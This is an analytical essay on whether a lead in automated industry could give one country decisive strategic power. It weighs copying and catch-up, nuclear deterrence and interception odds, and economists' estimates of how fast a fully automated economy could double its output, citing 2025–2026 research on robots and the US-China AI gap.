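Even if A could keep nothing secret, B would not catch up at once. Copying would close B's *knowledge gap*, the things A can do that B doesn't yet know how to do, but not its *capital gap*, the factories, machines and power stations that A has and B still has to build. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but it didn't have a bomb of its own until four years after the United States. Besides learning the design, it had to build the industry that produced the materials.

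China's efforts to make its own lithography machines show both gaps. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and simpler kind than EUV. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Even if China doubled its output every year, it would take almost five years to match ASML's current rate. China also has an EUV prototype, but it had made no chips by August. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that China was still far behind ASML in October.

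Low and colleagues use ASML's history to argue that forecasts of when China will produce lithography machines at commercial scale should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. AI could bring those dates forward by speeding up engineering, but China would still need to make the components, assemble the machines and build the chip factories that use them.

The same distinction applies to a whole economy. Suppose that in Binder's example, where a two-year head start gives A four times B's output, B receives all of A's blueprints on the day B begins to automate. The blueprints stop A from pulling further ahead, but B can catch up only by growing faster than A.

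B might grow faster than A by skipping A's failed designs or buying machines that A had to invent. If B doubled its output every nine months while A took 12 months, B would catch up after six years. B could also reinvest more. If A reinvested half its output and doubled every 20 months, as Binder estimates, while B reinvested everything and doubled every 12 months, B would catch up after five years. But until then, B would have nothing left for weapons, while A could spend half of its larger output on them.

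A rival that already has more industry than A is in a much better position. Suppose B starts with twice A's industrial output and copies A's automation technology one year after A begins using it. If automation doubles output every year, A will have only just caught up with B when B begins automating. The United States and China could be in this situation if the United States led in AI while China had the larger industrial base, so copying is a serious threat to an American lead over China. Russia would gain much less from copying, because the United States would still outproduce it by about 15 to one even if Russia obtained every blueprint on the first day.

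## The case that a smaller nuclear power can deter without catching up

Country B might be safe from country A even if it never copied A's technology. B only needs to keep enough weapons for a second strike, not match A's factories or arsenal. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, call this *sufficiency*. They argue that weapons beyond this level add no security, and that building them alarms rivals into responding. If they are right, the production ratio matters only if it helps A push B below that level.

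*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's work, quotes his view that a small nuclear force able to retaliate is equivalent to a large one. He thought the same of conventional armies, arguing that nobody can use a large army against a nuclear power. The claim about armies is too strong, because India carried out airstrikes deep inside nuclear-armed Pakistan in May 2025 (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

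Preble and Ruiz make a narrower claim than Waltz. They discuss only "simple" deterrence, which means dissuading a rival from launching a nuclear attack on a country's own people, territory and forces. Protecting allies is harder, because an enemy may doubt that a government would sacrifice one of its own cities for someone else's. B could therefore deter a nuclear attack on itself and still lose much of its influence abroad, as Goldstein and Salib expect of whoever loses the AGI race.

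Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. A could try to destroy B's weapons before launch, cut the communications that control them, or stop them in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI might help with all three, but doubt that it would help enough for A's leaders to take the risk.

### Nearly every weapon at once

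80,000 Hours' interview summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), gives the example of an attack that is 95 percent effective. That would be an overwhelming success in most wars, but if B has 600 warheads and A can stop 95 percent of them, on the ground or in the air, 30 would still arrive.

The table shows how close to perfect A would have to be at stopping warheads. It assumes that A has the same chance of stopping each warhead, and that stopping one does not change its chance of stopping another.

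| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive, out of 600 | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

To raise its interception rate from 95 to 99.9 percent, A would have to cut the share of warheads that get through by a factor of 50, and it would still face a 45 percent chance of losing at least one city. If B then doubled its force to 1,200 warheads, A's chance of stopping them all would fall from 55 to 30 percent.

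In practice, warheads travel in groups. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200. If all of B's warheads were on three such submarines, and A had a 95 percent chance of stopping each submarine, the average number arriving would still be 30. But there would be an 86 percent chance that none arrived and a 14 percent chance that at least 200 did. If B concentrated its warheads this way, A would have better odds of complete success, though failure would be far worse. B is better off spreading out its warheads and protecting them in several ways, so that one breakthrough can't expose them all.

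### Confidence without a rehearsal

A's leaders would want to know these odds before they acted. They could test an interceptor against one of their own missiles, but they could not rehearse against B's forces, because B might mistake a rehearsal for the start of a war. Simulations would be only as accurate as A's knowledge of things B works hard to keep secret.

Lalwani asks what would happen if someone told the American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it. Even if he did, he might not be sure enough to risk the country on it. To be certain of the locations, he would also have to be certain that the system had identified every decoy.

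Suppose A's analysts estimate that they can stop 99.99 percent of B's warheads, which gives a 94 percent chance that none arrives. But the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that B has a countermeasure the analysts have missed, which would let 5 percent of the warheads through. That lowers the chance that none arrives to 85 percent. More equipment of the same kind could never raise it above 90 percent, because B might still have the countermeasure.

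The United States may have come close to this situation in the 1980s. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 government study which found that, under generous assumptions, a new American missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. He adds that many Americans believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Yet in a January 1984 speech quoted by Preble and Ruiz, President Reagan told the Soviet people that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." A public speech is weak evidence of what he would have done in a crisis, but the favourable estimate clearly did not commit him to believing in victory.

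### How the rival adapts

B would also try to make A's estimates wrong. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many ways of doing this don't require advanced AI. B could cover roads with netting, build decoys, or have its mobile launchers move faster and transmit less. AI might even favour the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, that AI could make military deception more effective and so work as a "fog of war machine."

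Even if A can redesign its forces faster, as Pimpale expects, B can still deter A just by keeping it unsure whether it is ahead against some of B's forces. For a decisive advantage, A would have to know that it was ahead against all of them at the same time.

Adapting could make B safer from a deliberate attack, but it can also make accidental war more likely. A state that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch, or cut the number of steps a launch requires. Some states already have arrangements for retaliating after their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically. Goldstein and Salib think more countries might build automatic systems if they feared domination by a rival with AGI.

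### Resolve and economic size

A might also hope to frighten B into submission without disarming it. Winter-Levy thinks this would be hard, drawing on the nuclear strategy theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. If both countries can retaliate, neither can credibly threaten to destroy the other on purpose. But either can take steps that make an accident or uncontrolled escalation more likely, and wait for the other to back down. Winter-Levy says that a "balance of nerves" then matters more than the balance of power, so the advantage lies with the country that cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk.

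A little algebra makes the point clearer. Suppose a country loses V if it gives way. If it stands firm, it runs a risk p of a nuclear war that would cost it D. Standing firm is the better choice as long as pD is less than V, so:

largest risk a country will run = V/D

If B believes that giving way would end its regime, V might be half of D, and B would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If A wants only a favourable settlement in a distant region, V might be 1 percent of D, and A would back down once the risk passed 1 percent. The formula doesn't include either country's output. A's wealth would help if it paid for defences that made nuclear war less damaging to A. But even defences that cut A's losses to a tenth would raise its limit only to 10 percent, still far below B's.

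Winter-Levy and Lalwani point to North Korea as well as Russia. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get its way there too.

These cases don't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, though. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States, despite its wealth, failed to impose its will on Vietnam and the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States was, however, willing to use more force against these opponents. It fought long wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it has not attacked Russia or North Korea since they acquired nuclear weapons. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a small arsenal protects a country from invasion than it is for a general claim about political influence.

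### Layers of defence and tolerable losses

A large enough surplus might still overcome some of these difficulties. Pimpale points out that A would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground if it could shoot down the ones it missed, so its attack could be less thorough if its missile defence were stronger.

Suppose A builds three layers of defence, each of which stops 95 percent of the warheads that reach it. Of 600 warheads, an average of 30 get past the first layer, 1.5 past the second and 0.075 past the third. The chance that none arrives is 93 percent, even though any one layer alone would almost certainly let some through. If A could pay for several layers and B could not afford to respond, A's production lead would have greatly reduced B's chance of landing a warhead.

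This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. A decoy that fools one layer might fool the next, especially if they share sensors or software. If 1 percent of B's warheads have some feature that defeats all three layers, six will arrive no matter how many more layers of the same kind A builds. Winter-Levy also expects that a state facing perfect missile defences would look for ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. To close such gaps, A would need intelligence about what B had prepared, as well as production. A also has to pay for every layer, while B may be able to add decoys cheaply.

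A's leaders might also accept some losses. In the long-running debate Winter-Levy describes, most academic specialists think that a war in which even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through would be so devastating that it would hardly matter who "won." The American government has long held instead that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as *damage limitation*. Pimpale agrees that much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two," and thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war might be more willing to.

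Such tolerance matters a lot if A's defences are very good. If each warhead has a 99.9 percent chance of being stopped, the chance that none arrives is 55 percent, but the chance that no more than two arrive is 98 percent. Tolerance hardly helps if each warhead has only a 95 percent chance of being stopped. If each warhead that arrived destroyed one city, even a government prepared to lose 20 cities would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 or fewer.

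Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, objects to judging a war by which side ends up less badly damaged. He would ask whether the winner had gained anything worth the destruction, either by ending the war better off than it began or at least better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting. Britain was worse off after the Second World War than before it, but much better off than if it had let the Nazis win. Jervis thinks an all-out nuclear war would fail both tests.

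The second test matters most for A because it depends on what A expects to happen without a war. A country with a large and growing production lead can keep getting richer without fighting, so it has little to gain by risking even two cities. But if its leaders expect the lead to vanish, or fear that B will attack once it catches up, waiting looks worse and they might accept losses they would otherwise refuse. Jervis allows that a state may rationally start a war it expects to lose if it believes not fighting would be worse.

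### Coercion without war

A might not need to attack. It could build its forces openly and wait for B to conclude that resistance was hopeless. Pimpale thinks this could avoid any loss of life, and that the ability to disarm a rival would give A enormous bargaining power even if it never used its weapons. But an open build-up also lets B see what it has to counter.

There is some evidence that nuclear superiority helps in a crisis. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examines 52 pairs of opposing states in nuclear crises and finds that the state with the superior arsenal was more likely to win, even after allowing for conventional military strength. It treats power as a source of resolve, because superiority makes a state more willing to run risks, much as better defences raised A's limit in the formula above.

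Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, criticizes research of this kind for measuring superiority by warhead counts, which leave out other parts of a state's nuclear capability. American and Soviet records and interviews from the Cold War also suggest that leaders judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively. Preble and Ruiz examine four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and conclude that leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. Jervis, too, regards the Cuban crisis as more of a compromise than an American victory.

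*On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) helps explain how both sides could be partly right. In its mathematical model, greater nuclear capability can win a country better terms without a war, but only by raising the risk of disaster. Greater capability clearly improves security only in narrow circumstances. A could therefore gain something by threatening B and still end up less safe. None of this research measures the effect of a production lead by itself. A would first have to turn its factories into forces that B believed could disarm it. Winning concessions in a crisis is also much less than dictating terms.

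### Fast progress and temporary windows

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could undermine deterrence if it advances quickly enough. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that AI going from below human level to far above it within weeks or months "could really change the calculus." They write in their essay that fully automated AI research might bring a sudden jump in capabilities and threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict.

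They also concede that a threatened state may adapt too slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy writes that the Soviet Union was slow to respond, but that the advantage was never large enough for the United States to disarm it. Pimpale rates the advantage higher, saying the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. On either account, the Soviet Union left part of its deterrent exposed for years, despite having strong reasons to protect it.

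Even if progress were very rapid, there would be obstacles besides the time armed forces need to absorb new technology. Winter-Levy expects the danger of retaliation to weigh heavily on A's leaders, because they know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess what losing an AI race would mean. Geist argues that some of the technical problems may be impossible for even extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

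These delays would protect B only if it used the time. Suppose A needs 12 months to turn a breakthrough into forces it trusts, and B needs 12 months to restore its deterrent once it notices. B is ready when A is if it notices at once, but if it notices six months late, it is vulnerable for six months. B is less likely to notice late if A's advantage depends on new factories, which B can see.

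## How fast automated industry could double its output

Estimates of the doubling time T range from weeks to decades, partly because writers are estimating different things. Some calculate how fast output could grow once machines do all the work of making machines. Others forecast when, or whether, machines will be able to do that work. Binder's series on the industrial explosion assumes full automation and calculates how fast an economy could then grow.

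### Binder's input-output method

The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's series, is easiest to follow for an economy with a single good that serves as both material and machine. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up m dollars of materials, wears out w dollars of machines and needs c dollars of machines in place. If nobody consumes anything, everything left over becomes new machines, so:

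growth rate = (1 − m − w)/c

If m is 0.3, w is 0.1 and c is 1, then 60 cents of every dollar goes into new machines and the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. The new machines start producing at once, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or about 14 months.

A real economy makes many goods, and each takes a different combination of the others. Binder starts from the American input-output tables for 2017, which track purchases among 398 sectors. He adds the buildings and equipment each sector needs, how fast they wear out, and the public roads, water systems and power plants that industry depends on. The letters m, w and c then become tables of numbers. The solution is the mix of sectors that lets all of them grow together at the highest steady rate possible when the economy reinvests all its output. That rate is called the *Von Neumann growth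 rate*. In that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States today.

Binder then replaces the workers with robots and computers. A robot that works around the clock does the job of about four people, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about ten cents' worth of robot. Replacing any worker also takes about five cents' worth of data centre for each dollar of yearly wages. The computing figure relies on an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computation matches a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, which doesn't cover that whole range, Binder calculates that an economy whose plants run day and night would double in 1.5 years instead of 11 months.

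The table shows yearly growth rates, with doubling times in parentheses. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
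| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Ordinary saving | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots need fewer breaks than people but machines still have to cool down and be repaired. With lags included, the doubling time would be between nine months and 1.2 years.

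### Fuel, construction and saving

Poorer metal ores would barely slow growth. Binder estimates that they would lower the rate by about 0.02 a year, and aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a bigger problem, because people have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply, and building four times today's stock of machines and buildings would use up most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

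A fast-growing economy would therefore probably have to run on electricity after one or two doublings. Binder finds that, at projected 2030 costs and before accounting for lags and consumption, an economy powered entirely by nuclear plants could grow at 0.50 a year, and one powered by solar panels with four-hour batteries at 0.45. This slowdown is larger than the table shows, because the table's allowance for mining and fuel lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. The solar economy would double in about 22 months if lags reduced its growth by the same proportion as in the table.

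Construction lags matter more as growth speeds up, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been used to make more machines. Binder assumes that materials for structures wait six months on average, and equipment one month. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so this assumption is not especially optimistic. If the average wait were two years for structures and zero for equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, and output would still double every 17 months.

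Consumption makes a larger difference. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save:

growth rate = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the growth rate if everything is reinvested, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The last row of the table corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. But a government afraid of its rival might force saving well above what households would choose, and Binder expects competition between countries to push saving up.

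Binder also applies a coarser version of the method to 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Without Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, doubling times range from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with the United States at 1.3. The sample does not include China. Binder expects any industrial economy to give a similar result, since the rate depends on production methods, not size. If so, two automated rivals with similar saving rates would have about the same T.

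### Better methods and the limit set by energy

Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, and full automation would reverse those relative prices. Binder therefore calculates how much faster industry could grow using methods that already exist. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Allowing for lags, this raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, or a doubling in a little over nine months. Running every plant more like the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more robot labour in place of other machinery would raise it further.

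Some old methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. Labour-saving investment has made workers far more productive since then, but it has more than halved the rate at which American industry could reproduce itself if labour were free. Growth speeds up substantially when Binder lets each sector choose among methods from five years. His central estimate, using all these changes, is a doubling time of four to eight months. That still assumes full reinvestment and leaves out rising mining and fuel costs. With ordinary saving, the formula above gives about seven to fourteen months.

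More advanced technology might allow much faster doubling, but so far Binder has calculated only the limit that energy sets. A power system cannot double faster than it can produce the energy needed to build another one. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, largely because manufacturers make them to last for decades. Panels designed to work for one year could be much thinner. Binder estimates that a system of such panels and the factories that make them could double in ten days to a month.

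The energy calculation gives an upper limit that the rest of the economy might never get near, so it doesn't show that automated industry as a whole could double within weeks. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder has not yet worked out how fast they could reproduce themselves. With today's methods, making energy free would raise the economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

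### Why the first doubling is slow

All these rates describe an economy that has already built up its machine and metal industries. Binder illustrates the delay before that point with a simple model. Investors divert a fraction f of the existing economy's output each year into a separate, fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. If that industry grows at rate g and needs c dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, it catches up with the old economy, and so doubles total output, after:

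time to first doubling = ln(1 + gc/f)/g

If f is 13 percent of output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, the first doubling takes around five years. If f is 0.1 percent, it takes about 12 years. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only seven years because most of the growth comes from the automated industry itself. A country could therefore begin with a small experimental zone and still end up with an enormous industry, though it could lose the lead because of the delay.

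In Binder's sector-by-sector transition model, each sector's growth depends on its installed machines and on what other sectors need, and consumption never falls below today's level. If plants run day and night, the economy saves half its output, and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The first doubling takes as long as in the simpler version that keeps today's working hours, because construction lags and extra consumption roughly cancel the gain from longer hours.

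Machinery and metals can double within months because today's output is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Power expands more slowly because the sector is already large and power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity they sell. The economy first has to build machine factories, then use the machines to build power plants. Once energy has doubled, most of this reorganization is over and growth approaches the Von Neumann rate.

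Extreme sacrifice would not help A much at first. Saving more than about 70 percent of output brings no further gain in Binder's model, because the capital-goods industries can't expand faster. Scrapping unneeded buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. An economy that saves only 30 percent and waits a year for new capital takes 6.7 years to double its output for the first time.

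The model assumes that full automation suddenly becomes available in today's economy. By the time AI can do all the work, companies may have built many more robots and machine tools, which would shorten the first doubling. That doubling could take longer if investors hesitate or the first automated construction projects go badly.

### Whether doublings would get shorter

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates a similar starting pace with two rough methods. The first notes that American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the worth of its physical capital, so it could in principle replace that capital in two years. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less because they think AI could run factories two to four times as productively. The second method considers a $100,000 robot that does the work of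 six people earning $40,000 a year each. The robot pays for itself in five months, but accounting for building the factories that make such robots raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the manufacturing comparison, and all these estimates depend on the cost of existing equipment. Davidson and Hadshar also give different doubling times, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also estimate that a robot could pay for itself in under six months, but their example of factories building factories gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

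Davidson and Hadshar expect output to rise before robots take over physical work. AI could watch workers through cameras and microphones and tell each of them what to do next. They estimate that this would double each worker's output and that better-run organizations would then triple it. Office workers moving into manual jobs would also double the manual workforce. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains would raise output about tenfold.

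A tenfold rise is more than three doublings, so A could gain a lot by achieving it first. But it happens only once, and B could catch up as soon as it had similar AI, without waiting for robots. The estimate is also much less secure than the growth rates that follow it, partly because workers with perfect instructions would still need machines. It also assumes that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Binder uses official American statistics that compare output with all inputs, including machines. They show that a plant in the top tenth produces only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

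Growth in robot numbers could then speed up as manufacturers learn from experience. Companies in many industries make their products more cheaply as they produce more. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from data on other industries that this would happen after every one to five doublings of output. The figure for the American economy as a whole is three.

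Suppose the first doubling of output takes a year. At a constant growth rate, ten doublings take ten years. They take 7.5 years if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, about 5.4 if it doubles after every three, and about two if it doubles after every doubling. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three still take a year each, so a short initial lead would benefit from the later acceleration only if A could preserve it until then.

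Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the eventual limit on doubling speed. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains and bodies that can carry out complex tasks. They conclude that self-replicating machines might one day double in days or weeks. Living things show that such rates are physically possible, but flies and rats don't have to make computer chips or machine tools. The learning-curve calculation has a similar weakness, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. If some other kind of equipment improves more slowly than robots do, it will limit how fast output can double.

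### The supply of robots

People will have to build the first large generation of robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Under those assumptions, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

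The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. A humanoid robot uses 20 to 40 of them, and current world production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is unlimited and more than two years in most Western countries, although an American car plant could switch to making robots in six to ten months. Denain and Rivière leave out robots building other robots and help from superhuman AI, so later growth could be much faster than they estimate.

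In Binder's transition model, an economy running day and night has more than 20 million robots around year four, roughly in line with the higher end of these estimates. If each does the work of four people, that is a workforce of 80 million. The number of robots may therefore not limit growth for long once production gets going, but it could determine who starts first. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reported in July that Tesla had not disclosed any verified Optimus robots from its new production line. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there was "no existing supply chain" for the parts. The largest humanoid manufacturer was Unitree, a Chinese company.

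### Economists' doubts about full automation

Most economists expect far less growth than Binder does, though they are usually forecasting a world in which people still do much of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would add only about 7 percent to output over ten years.

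Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, explain why large advances in AI might produce such small gains. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest limits everything else. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0.5, their preferred value, the exponent is 1. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so doing all of it instantly and for free would raise output by only 2 percent. Cognitive work is about a third of the economy by their estimate, and doing all of it that way would raise output by 50 percent. The result is sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.75, the same automation of cognitive work would more than triple output.

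Jones and Tonetti's simulation continues the automation trend of the past 70 years. Growth speeds up, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher in 2060. They call these numbers preliminary, and they estimated the past rate of automation by asking ChatGPT. A later version lowers one of the main inputs, the minimum yearly amount by which machines have improved faster than people, from five percentage points to three.

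Full automation leads to explosive growth in one of their three scenarios, but for the next 75 years that scenario looks almost the same as one in which people always remain necessary for some tasks. Growth starts slowly because they assume that AI will spread through the economy at roughly the historical pace. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes this argument and notes that AI itself could still advance rapidly in the meantime.

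Other writers accept that bottlenecks slow growth but expect AI to remove them sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing at only 13 percent a year by 2040, a rate that doubles output in 5.7 years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30 percent, which would double output in 2.6 years or less. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

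Physical work could be the longest-lasting bottleneck. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as automating an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing 22 percent a year, the model automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. On these assumptions, an industrial explosion would come about 80 years after AI had automated cognitive work.

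Those dates depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If computing power doubled every year instead, physical work would become automatable in about 27 years. The example also sets the world's computing capacity at 10^22 operations a year, while the paper's introduction gives 10^22 a second, about 30 million times as much. Changing only that figure makes physical work automatable in about six years. But the example has only half a million workers to replace, and a real workforce would need far more computation. The example shows how a long gap could arise but is poor evidence for its length.

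Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model robots as a population. Their main scenario assumes that people keep organizing the manufacturing. It starts with one billion humanoids in 2050, a figure based on outside forecasts, and reaches about four billion in 2100, an average growth rate of 2.8 percent a year. They then add robots that help build other robots. In the simplest case, this production becomes self-sustaining if each robot contributes to more than one successor before it wears out. They have no data on that rate, so they test different values.

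For humanoid robots to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every 15 months. Zaccone and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, but Binder considers a similar doubling time conservative. He assumes that robots already do all the work, while Zaccone and colleagues' scenario requires that pace from 2025, when people still build nearly every robot. The disagreement is therefore mainly about when robots can replace people in production.

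### What remains in dispute after full automation

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude from a review of economic models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if AI did no research. This agrees with Binder, who argues that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen. But natural resources could still affect how much growth speeds up. Suppose land and other resources in fixed supply always receive 5 percent of income. In that case, long-run growth depends on improvements in technology:

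growth rate = rate of technological improvement/(1 − share of income earned by reproducible inputs)

About a third of income now goes to machines and other capital, and most of the rest goes to people, whose number machines cannot increase. After full automation, capital's share could rise to 95 percent. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, annual growth would then rise from 1.5 percent to 20 percent, and output would double in about 3.5 years. This is still much slower than Binder's estimate, because he assumes that more capital can extract more scarce resources, while in this model their supply is fixed, which permanently slows growth. Trammell and Korinek think hard resource limits are unlikely to constrain growth soon, since people still use so little of the available sunlight. Growth could therefore exceed 20 percent for some time.

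A country building up its military wouldn't need to automate its whole economy either. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines could drive rapid growth by making more machines, even if consumer services still needed people. Binder's rate depends mainly on mining, power, construction and manufacturing. A's industrial output could then grow much faster than its total economy, in which case economists' forecasts of total output would understate its military potential.

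But there could be bottlenecks inside those industries too. If people remain essential for 5 percent of tasks, then under the Jones and Tonetti formula with σ at 0.5, output can rise at most 20-fold, even if machines become infinitely productive at everything else. Growth then falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. A would get a little over four doublings before its growth slowed, and B could later catch up by reaching the same limit.

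## How long leads in AI and industry last

No country has automated its industry, so nobody can measure how long a lead in automated industry lasts. Researchers have measured the gaps between the United States and China in several things that automated industry would need. The United States leads in AI models and computing power, and China leads in factories and electricity, so it is hard to tell which would be country A.

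### The gap between AI models

In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

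chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own published results suggest a gap of only two months. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but its estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included two that were not public. A developer can choose to report the tests on which its model does best, and public test questions may have been in the model's training data.

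The gap looks even smaller by other measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

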